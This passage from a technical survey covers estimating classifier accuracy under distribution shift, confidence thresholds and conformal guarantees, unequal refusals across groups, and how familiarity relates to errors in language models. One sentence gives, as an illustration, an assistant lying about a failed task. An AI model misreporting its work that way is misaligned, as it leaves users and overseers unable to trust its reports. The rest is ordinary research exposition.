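Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses a model's confidence scores to estimate its error rate on new data, which a shift alarm doesn't provide. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a threshold so that the share of familiar inputs whose confidence scores fall below it equals the model's error rate on familiar data. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is the estimated new error rate.

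For example, suppose a model gets eight of ten familiar inputs right, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55.

A threshold of 0.70 leaves two below it, matching the two errors. Ten new inputs have these confidences:

0.99, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.68, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51.

Four of the ten new confidences are below 0.70, so ATC estimates the accuracy at 60 per cent. Averaging the confidences would give 78 per cent. ATC's estimate is correct if exactly four answers are wrong, whichever four they are, so the method can estimate accuracy well even when it can't identify the errors.

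On new versions of ImageNet photographs, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 points for the average confidence method. But when the new images showed unseen subclasses of known categories, ATC's average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement across a collection of networks, where the check on single images described earlier compared one classifier with a larger model. They start from a known pattern: if one plots many networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a line after a transformation:

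Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. They found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can estimate a and b from agreement and then use them to predict accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial snow, the agreement line has a = 0.766 and b = −0.266. For a network with 94 per cent accuracy on ordinary images, Φ⁻¹(0.94) = 1.555, so the line predicts an accuracy of Φ(0.766 × 1.555 − 0.266) = 82.2 per cent on the snowy images. The line fitted to the networks' true accuracies gives 81.5 per cent.

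The next table compares ATC with ALine-D, a refined version of this method. R² measures how closely agreement follows a line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns give the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points.

| New data | R² of agreement line | ATC | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
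| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Tissue samples (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Camera-trap photographs (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

Both methods did much worse on the last two datasets, where the agreement line fits poorly. Engineers can see the poor fit without labels, so ALine-D has a warning sign that ATC lacks. ALine-D needs several networks, although saved copies from different stages of one training run also worked reasonably well. The matching lines seem to be specific to neural networks, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that they occur under every shift.

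### Reweighting the labelled data

If the shift changes only how common each kind of input is, engineers can reweight the errors they have already measured. Hospitals present a further difficulty, because doctors order a test only for some patients, and only those patients have labels. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems. In its simplest form, their formula for the error rate at a new hospital is

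error = average over the first hospital's patients of [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] · [D / π(x)] · L.

The first ratio compares how common patients with features x are at the two hospitals. D is 1 if the patient was tested and 0 otherwise, π(x) is the probability of being tested, and L is 1 if the model was wrong. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients at the first hospital.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
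|---|---|---|
| Share at the first hospital | 80% | 20% |
| Share at the new hospital | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of being tested | 50% | 10% |
| Patients tested | 400 | 20 |
| Errors among them | 20 | 4 |
| Weight of each error | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 3 / 0.1 = 30 |

The model was wrong for 24 of the 420 tested patients, or 5.7 per cent. The weighted estimate for the new hospital is (20 × 1 + 4 × 30)/1,000, or 14 per cent. This estimate is fragile, because one more error among the older patients would raise it by three points.

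Ulichney and Coston make the estimate more stable by adding a model that predicts the loss from the patient's features. They tested their method on intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. Across three hospitals with different patient populations, it had less bias than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. With real laboratory results, the methods sometimes disagreed, and the missing labels made it impossible to tell which was right.

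### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose a lender's model predicts which applicants will repay a loan. A recession begins, and the same kinds of people apply but many more of them default. The inputs, the model's confidence and its agreement with other models stay the same, so any method that estimates accuracy from these alone gives the same estimate as before. No method that works without labels can detect a fall in accuracy when the relation between inputs and correct labels changes but the inputs don't.

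A visible change in the inputs isn't enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on new data. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, this accuracy can be determined only if the known data and the assumptions about the shift determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. They also show that two common assumptions about the shift can imply different accuracies for the same data.

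A hypothetical model diagnoses an illness whenever a patient coughs. Of 1,000 patients, 250 are ill and 225 of those cough. Of the 750 healthy patients, 75 cough. The model makes 100 errors, or 10 per cent. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 30 to 50 per cent. If patients with and without a cough are each as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift), the error rate rises to 14.3 per cent. If the illness has spread but its symptoms are unchanged (label shift), half the patients are now ill and the error rate is still 10 per cent. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases. In a real outbreak, as Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, mutations or vaccines may change the symptoms too, so neither assumption would hold.

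Faulty data can create the same ambiguity. A rise in recorded coughing might come from a change in the patients or from an error in the software that fills in their records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change in older data with known labels, then measures the model's performance on that data. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of change generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. The method still depends on correctly identifying what changed.

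Each method therefore relies on something besides the new inputs:

| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Running bound on errors | True labels for a representative sample of new inputs |
| Detectron and D3M | The labelling rule stays the same, and harmful shifts make models disagree more |
| ATC | The threshold that matches the error rate on familiar data also matches it on new data |
| Agreement between models | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line |
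| Reweighting | The relation between inputs and labels stays the same, the old data include every kind of new input, and recorded features explain who gets tested |
| Reproducing the shift | The reproduced changes match what really happened |

Engineers can check some of these conditions, such as whether the old data include older patients. But Ulichney and Coston note that unlabelled data can't directly confirm that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. In their simulations, every estimator became more biased as that relation changed.

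A few hundred labels can be enough to estimate a model's current error rate, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If the model gets 10 per cent of 400 randomly chosen recent inputs wrong, its error rate on all recent inputs is probably between about 7 and 13 per cent. But the labels may arrive late. A hospital that predicts which patients will die within 14 days has to wait two weeks to learn whether today's predictions were right, and a lender may wait years.

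## Answering only when confident, and what a shift does to the guarantees

Until labels arrive, a deployed model still has to answer or refuse each new input. The theory of selective prediction covers where to set the confidence threshold and how to guarantee the resulting error rate. The standard guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the data used to set the threshold.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 1, a refusal costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average and refusing costs c. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, or

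p ≥ 1 − c.

This rule, given earlier for catching errors on known classes, is called Chow's rule and comes from his paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). With c = 0.2, one error is as bad as five refusals, and the system should answer when p is at least 0.8. With c = 0.05, one error is as bad as twenty refusals, and the threshold rises to 0.95. The table applies both thresholds to 100 inputs, of which 60 have p = 0.99, 30 have p = 0.90 and 10 have p = 0.60.

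| Policy | Answers | Expected errors | Total cost, c = 0.2 | Total cost, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Answer if p ≥ 0.8 | 90 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Answer if p ≥ 0.95 | 60 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 2.6 |

The strictest policy makes the fewest errors, but at c = 0.2 its total loss is higher than that of answering everything. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, the system only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, so it can follow the rule without exact probabilities.

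The system's probability estimates need to be accurate. If only 70 per cent of the 30 answers rated 0.90 are right, the average loss per answer is 0.3, and the system should have refused them at c = 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

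It can also be hard to say how much worse an error is than a refusal, for instance when an error harms a patient and a refusal takes up a doctor's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes an alternative that doesn't require this comparison. The operator sets a maximum error rate, and the system answers as many inputs as it can within that limit.

### Certifying an error rate

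Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to do this for a network that is already trained, using m labelled examples that it hasn't seen:

1. Rank the examples by the network's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the ranking, and count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate among accepted inputs.
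4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The bound is the value of b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The left side is the chance of k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. At any higher rate, so few errors would have a probability below δ. With no errors in 300 accepted cases and δ = 0.05, the sum reduces to (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives b = 0.0099. The operator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. Three errors in 300 would raise the bound to about 2.6 per cent.

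The bound can fail at each threshold the search tries, so the method divides δ by the number of steps, log₂ m rounded up. With 5,000 examples there are 13 steps, so if the model makes no errors on 300 accepted cases, the method can only certify an error rate of at most 1.8 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance that the guarantee would fail. With a target error rate of 1 per cent, the network answered 78.6 per cent of a separate set of test images and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong. With a target of 5 per cent, it answered 96 per cent and got 4.9 per cent wrong. The bound is valid for any confidence score, including an unfamiliarity score, but if the score ranks errors badly, the system must refuse more inputs to meet the same target.

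### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of refusing, and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. One version gives each labelled calibration example a score of one minus the model's probability for the correct class. With 99 examples, it takes the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. Class probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 would produce a set containing the first two classes.

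The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee requires no other assumptions about the data or the model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free".

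A system could answer only when the set contains one class, but the 90 per cent guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. If 80 of 100 inputs get a single answer, all ten misses could be among them, for an error rate of 12.5 per cent. Conformal risk control also limits the average of losses other than misses, and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes it as a bridge to selective prediction. But the method requires a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold moves, and the error rate among answered inputs can do both. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a bound for this case from how stable the chosen threshold is when the calibration data change.

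### What breaks under shift

Both guarantees apply to inputs like those in the calibration data. After a shift, different inputs may pass the threshold, or the same confidence score may correspond to a different chance of being right. The certificate then no longer bounds the error rate.

As with accuracy estimates, no method works for every shift. Zhao points out that if a kind of input never occurred in the original data, that data can't show which answer to it is right. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either an assumption about the shift or a system that can refuse to answer. Refusing every input of the new kind would preserve the guarantee, but the system would have to recognise those inputs, and it would lose any right answers it would have given to them.

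### Question answering on new domains

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested how a system handles a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT, an early language model that is small by current standards, to find answers in Wikipedia passages, using a question collection called SQuAD. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which included news articles and trivia. The model got 81 per cent of the SQuAD questions right, between 40 and 48 per cent on four of the other collections, and 18 per cent on the fifth.

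Softmax confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80 per cent of the time on SQuAD questions and 45 per cent on unfamiliar ones, so a single threshold let the model answer too many unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate error predictor, a random forest that used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and one other collection, which was never the one used in the test. They also trained an outlier detector with the same type of model, features and data, but it predicted the question's source instead of whether the answer was right. The table shows the share of questions that a system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80 or 90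 per cent.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9 | 14.3 |
| Softmax | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Error predictor, trained on two collections | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The outlier detector and the error predictor differ only in their training labels, so the comparison between them is unusually well controlled. Training on the question's source instead of the model's errors lowered coverage by about 18 points.

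Even the error predictor's ranking was far from perfect. When its accuracy was 80 per cent overall, its answers were right 89 per cent of the time on the familiar SQuAD questions and 60 per cent of the time on the unfamiliar ones. Its advantage over softmax came almost entirely from familiar questions. By the paper's figures, it answered roughly 76 per cent of them, against 59 per cent for softmax, while both systems answered a little over a third of the unfamiliar ones. The advantage nearly disappeared when all the test questions were of one kind.

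### Satellite images under cloud and noise

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar test on satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on the features of each of 16 image encoders, some pretrained on satellite data and some on ordinary photographs. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clean images to 34 per cent at the third level of cloud and 15 per cent at the fifth.

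On clean images, refusing the 10 per cent of inputs with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption increased. For some of the most overconfident encoders it became slightly negative, meaning the refused answers were right more often than the accepted ones. Under sensor noise, the gain was negative for three of these encoders, all pretrained on satellite data. Under cloud, it was negative only for a baseline with random features.

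Part of this decline was unavoidable. Refusing a tenth of the inputs can raise an accuracy of 84 per cent to at most 93 per cent, but it can raise an accuracy of 15 per cent to at most 17 per cent. At the highest level, the simulated cloud covered the whole image, and a sensible system would refuse far more than a tenth of such images.

Lehmann and colleagues also report the excess AURC, the part of the AURC that a perfect ranking would remove. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 and 0.201 at the third and fifth levels of cloud. For classifiers with these average accuracies, ranking the answers at random would give roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 respectively. So confidence probably still ranked the answers somewhat better than chance under cloud, but much less well than on clean images.

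Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, didn't help when the researchers fitted that constant on clean images. At the third level of cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the satellite encoders was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents uncertainty about its own parameters, roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The study used synthetic corruption and never retrained the encoders, so real clouds or fully retrained models could give different results.

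Confidence can also fail to reflect missing evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when the model received a third as many frames of each video.

### Repairs and what they require

Under covariate shift, reweighting the calibration examples can restore a conformal guarantee, just as reweighting errors can correct an estimated error rate. This requires knowing or estimating the weights, and Zhao notes that estimating them for complex inputs is itself a hard problem of learning under shift.

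In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent. Their target was 90 per cent precision, where precision is the share of accepted requests that the classifier sorted correctly. When requests outside the known intents rose to 30 per cent of the traffic, precision fell to 75.3 per cent. Reweighting with the exact new proportions raised it to 93.5 per cent, with coverage of 45.5 per cent. Reweighting with estimated proportions gave higher coverage but lower precision.

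When the correct answers changed but the inputs didn't, the weights had no input shift to correct. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3 per cent under a small shift of this kind, but cut coverage by about half. At twice that severity, the recalibrated system refused everything because it could no longer meet its target, which is at least a safe failure.

Calibrating on mixed domains requires less knowledge of the new distribution, but the extra domain has to resemble that distribution. In the question-answering tests, examples from one trivia collection helped most with another trivia collection that also used web snippets. No other collection helped much with questions that required combining several facts. Training an error predictor on SQuAD alone gained 5.4 points of coverage over softmax, and adding examples from a second collection gained another 2.4, so most of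 the benefit didn't depend on examples from outside SQuAD.

A system can add an unfamiliarity check to its confidence threshold, as SIRC does. Lehmann and colleagues' SHRUG-FM decides when to withhold a map of floods, landslides or burn scars by combining how unusual the geophysical inputs are, how unusual the features are, and the model's own uncertainty. They suggest that such signals could help where confidence fails, but didn't test this.

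In their own measurements, the encoders pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident under corruption, and their features also changed less. A check based on those features may therefore work least well where overconfidence is greatest. It works only if harmful shifts change the features more than harmless ones do.

### Who gets refused

A confidence threshold can also affect groups within the same data very differently. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which models rely on misleading cues. In one, a model is trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Patients with this fluid often have a chest tube as treatment, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who haven't yet been treated.

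Letting the model decline inputs it was uncertain about raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But on CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour from photographs of faces, it lowered accuracy for the group where accuracy was already lowest. On MultiNLI, a language task, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the model answered only half of all inputs, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77 to 95 per cent.

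To explain this, Jones and colleagues define an answer's margin as its confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of t, the model withholds every answer whose margin is between −t and t. The next table gives an invented example with a threshold of 1, in which each group's margins follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

| Group | Share of inputs | Mean margin | Accuracy without refusals | Accuracy with refusals | Refused |
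|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| B | 10% | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| C | 10% | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 62% |
| All | 100% | | 76% | 88% | 51% |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points, but group C's accuracy falls because its most confident answers are mostly wrong. Group B has the most refusals because its margins are closest to zero, even though group C's answers are much worse. An operator who looked only at the bottom row would miss these differences between groups.

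Jones and colleagues got better results by training the model to minimise its loss on the worst group. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any refusals, and refusing then helped the worst group as well. The training needs a group label for every example, and these labels aren't always available. They left open how to judge whether unequal refusal rates are fair.

Another option is to certify each group separately, but this takes many labels. Priye and colleagues consider a maximum error rate of 10 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance that any certificate is wrong. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a single group needs 179 accepted examples for an 80 per cent chance of getting a certificate. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9 per cent.

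Merging groups reduces the number of certificates, but it can hide the differences between groups that the certificates were meant to reveal. When Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within meaningful categories of request, coverage fell by 17 to 25 points. With fifty separate groups, a group with fewer than 66 accepted examples can't get a certificate even if the model makes no errors on it. A system that answers only where it has a certificate will refuse everyone in that group.

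## Familiarity and error in language models

The image classifiers and question-answering systems described so far had known training sets, so researchers could choose test data from outside them. A large language model learns from much of the public web, and its developer usually doesn't publish the exact data. Almost any topic a user raises will have come up somewhere in training. A question can still be new in its wording, the facts it requires or the steps needed to answer it.

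Language models are also trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in general text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. A conversation in which an assistant lies about a failed task may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the post-training data. "Out of distribution" therefore has no single meaning for these models, and researchers use proxies for it.

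One is perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a model. For a text of n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it),

and perplexity is the exponential of this. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had chosen among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, where the log-perplexity is 0.

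Another stand-in is the popularity of the person, place or thing that a question is about. Researchers usually estimate it from Wikipedia page views or from the number of statements in Wikidata, a related database. *LMEnt* (2025) trained its own small models on Wikipedia, so it could measure frequency directly by counting the passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer.

A monitor can also measure how far a text is from a reference collection, for instance by applying the Mahalanobis distance to the model's activations. These measures can give different results. For example, a plainly worded question about an obscure village has a rare subject but may have ordinary perplexity.

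### Rare facts

The best case for familiarity as a predictor of errors comes from factual recall. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect more errors on rare facts. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and use the language model as a classifier by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold. The model's rate of false statements when it generates text is then at least

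2 × (error rate on the test) − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration and tends to be small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't distinguish a birthday it has never seen from the 364 wrong dates. Its error rate on such statements is about one half, and the bound comes to nearly 1.

The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They are predicting an error rate, and after post-training a model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know".

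Mallen and colleagues had already found the pattern in 2022 using PopQA, a test with 14,000 questions about entities of varying popularity. According to *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), larger models remembered more about popular entities but still needed to look up facts about obscure ones.

Current models store far more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually complete it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model answered four questions about it correctly most of the time, two of them in reverse. For example, the model had to name both the club where Oasis played their first gig and the band that first played there. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results in percentages. Popular facts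 come from the most-viewed fifth of pages and rare ones from the least-viewed fifth. The last two rows cover only encoded facts.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Known without thinking | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| Known with thinking | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

Rare facts are mostly present in the model but harder to retrieve. The model recovers many of them through thinking, in which it writes out intermediate text before answering.

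Popularity predicts errors, but weakly. Suppose a monitor received equal numbers of popular and rare facts and flagged every rare one, and that each fact the model didn't know counted as an error. When the model answered without thinking, the monitor would catch 70 per cent of the errors, but the model would know 63 per cent of the flagged facts. The AUROC of this yes-or-no flag would be 0.64. With thinking, the model would know 83 per cent of the flagged facts and the AUROC would be 0.67. It would rise even though the gap in error rates between rare and popular facts had narrowed, because errors had become rarer. These estimates leave out the middle three-fifths of pages, where popularity probably predicts errors less well.

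Calderon and colleagues asked each question once in words close to the Wikipedia text and once in a more natural phrasing, and found no significant effect in 104 comparisons. But reversing the questions made them harder to answer from recall. GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of questions about encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse, although reversed questions were no harder when the model could pick from a list. A monitor that measured only how unusual the words were would probably miss both factors that made recall difficult.

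An entity's popularity affects more than recall. *CommonWhy* (2026) reports that models were worse at explaining causes when a question involved an obscure entity, even though questions about popular and obscure entities relied on the same commonsense rules.

Unfamiliar context can also make a model reject familiar facts it had accepted. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) placed 100 statements before a true one and asked 21 open models whether the true one was correct. In some tests, all 100 came from well-known fiction, such as a statement about the city of Bikini Bottom. In others, all 100 used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk. The statements with invented names generally led models to reject more of the true statements they had previously accepted, often over half.

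But a model can be wrong more often about popular subjects, even when it recalls more about them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of the expected knowledge about an entity that a model produced, and precision, the share of what it produced that was right. From the least to the most popular entities, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, so whether precision rises or falls with popularity depends on the model.

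### Rare tasks

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT models to decode messages at every shift from 1 to 25. The models had almost no success except at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the web. They did better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 2. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that the task is useful because the number of steps depends on the shift, so researchers can separate how hard a version is from how common it is.

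The same group then repeated several of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). They found that most of the difference between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model was 99.9 per cent accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100 per cent accurate with first letters, although it used far more tokens for the second letters.

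The difference returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy also depended on the probability of the correct answer. On shift ciphers, it was 47 per cent when the hidden message was an improbable string of words and 92 per cent when it was a probable one.

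The accuracy figures are more than two years old, so current models may well do better, but the pattern will probably hold up better than the figures. Rarity doesn't cause errors when a task is well within the model's ability, but it can when the task is near the model's limit. A familiarity score alone can't distinguish these cases, because the task is equally rare in both.

### Low perplexity and a wrong answer

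Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a wrong answer can have a log-perplexity close to zero. Their example is a model that has to copy a string of bits. The proof covers a broad class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and assumes that the model always outputs its most probable next bit. It has three steps:

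1. Suppose the model copies some string α correctly and confidently, however long the string gets. Flip one bit to make a new string β.
2. In these transformers, changing a small enough fraction of the input changes the output probabilities only slightly. If the strings are long enough, the model given β therefore still outputs α, which is wrong by one bit.
3. Measure the log-perplexity of the correct answer, β. Only the flipped bit is surprising. Its contribution has an upper limit, because the computer never rounds a probability down to zero, and averaging over more and more bits makes its effect vanish.

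For example, suppose the model gives every correct bit a probability of 0.999, except the flipped one, which gets 0.001. The copy is wrong whether it has 20 bits or 1,000, but the log-perplexity is 0.35 with 20 bits and only 0.008 with 1,000 (a perplexity of 1.008).

A runtime monitor is at a further disadvantage because it doesn't have the correct answer and can only score the model's own output. In this example, the model assigns high probability to every bit of that output, including the wrong one, so checking the single most surprising token instead of the average wouldn't help.

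Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when they asked it to copy a row of zeros ending in a one. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to stop too early. The proof concerns specially chosen long inputs and doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. A short factual answer has too few tokens for averaging to hide much.

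They also trained a transformer to determine whether a bitstring contains an odd number of ones, saving copies throughout training. On strings of up to 16 bits, like those in training, copies with lower log-perplexity scored higher (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. Because the experiment compared versions of a model, it gives reason for caution about using perplexity to choose a model for unfamiliar inputs, but only indirect evidence about using it to rank individual answers.

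### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model can also recognise the subject of a question without knowing the fact needed to answer it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signals of this recognition in small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, where each direction often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They found some directions that were active almost only for entities the model knew something about, and others almost only for entities it didn't know. The same directions distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, songs and cities.

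To test whether these directions affect the model's behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of one direction d to the activations x:

x_new = x + αd.

Adding the "unknown entity" direction made the smallest Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Adding the "known entity" direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

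This kind of recognition can cause errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. When a user asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the features for known names were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

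An unfamiliarity score based on names would have rated the Karpathy question as the safer one. Ferrando and colleagues defined a known entity as one for which the model got at least two attributes right, which leaves plenty of other attributes that it might get wrong. (Correctness probes, which also read activations, aim to predict whether the answer itself is right.)

### Familiar puzzles with one changed detail

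In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so the answer is just that three days have passed. It altered 30 riddles in this way and tested them on 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

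The nine models got 84.9 per cent of the original riddles right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least. People got 50.5 per cent of the original riddles right and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

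To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers measured each model's familiarity with the original riddles by giving it the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more familiar a model was with a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76).

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles. The best of the eleven models they tested solved nearly all the originals but often repeated the standard solution on variants where it no longer applied. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped, but the models still did worse on the variants than on the originals. Fascendini and colleagues ran all their tests with extended thinking switched off, so their figures may overstate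 the problem for models that think before answering.

Altered puzzles are rare in ordinary use, but similar situations are easy to imagine, such as a patient whose symptoms match a textbook case except for one detail that changes the diagnosis. A prompt describing this patient would get a low unfamiliarity score from any method that averages over all its words.

### When an update damages popular facts

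Familiarity can also mislead after a developer changes a model. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied how teaching a model a new fact affects its answers about related facts. They built a graph of 432,562 facts, linking those that share an entity. They then trained four Qwen and Gemma models on altered facts, such as "the capital of France is Lyon", and tested them on facts up to five links away that they had previously gotten right.

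In all four models, popular facts, meaning those whose answer appears in many other facts, were more likely to become wrong than rare ones. Updates to popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, although this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Confusion between similar names explained few of the errors. Pairs of entities with nearly identical names had an error rate of 63.5 per cent but made up less than 1 per cent of all pairs.

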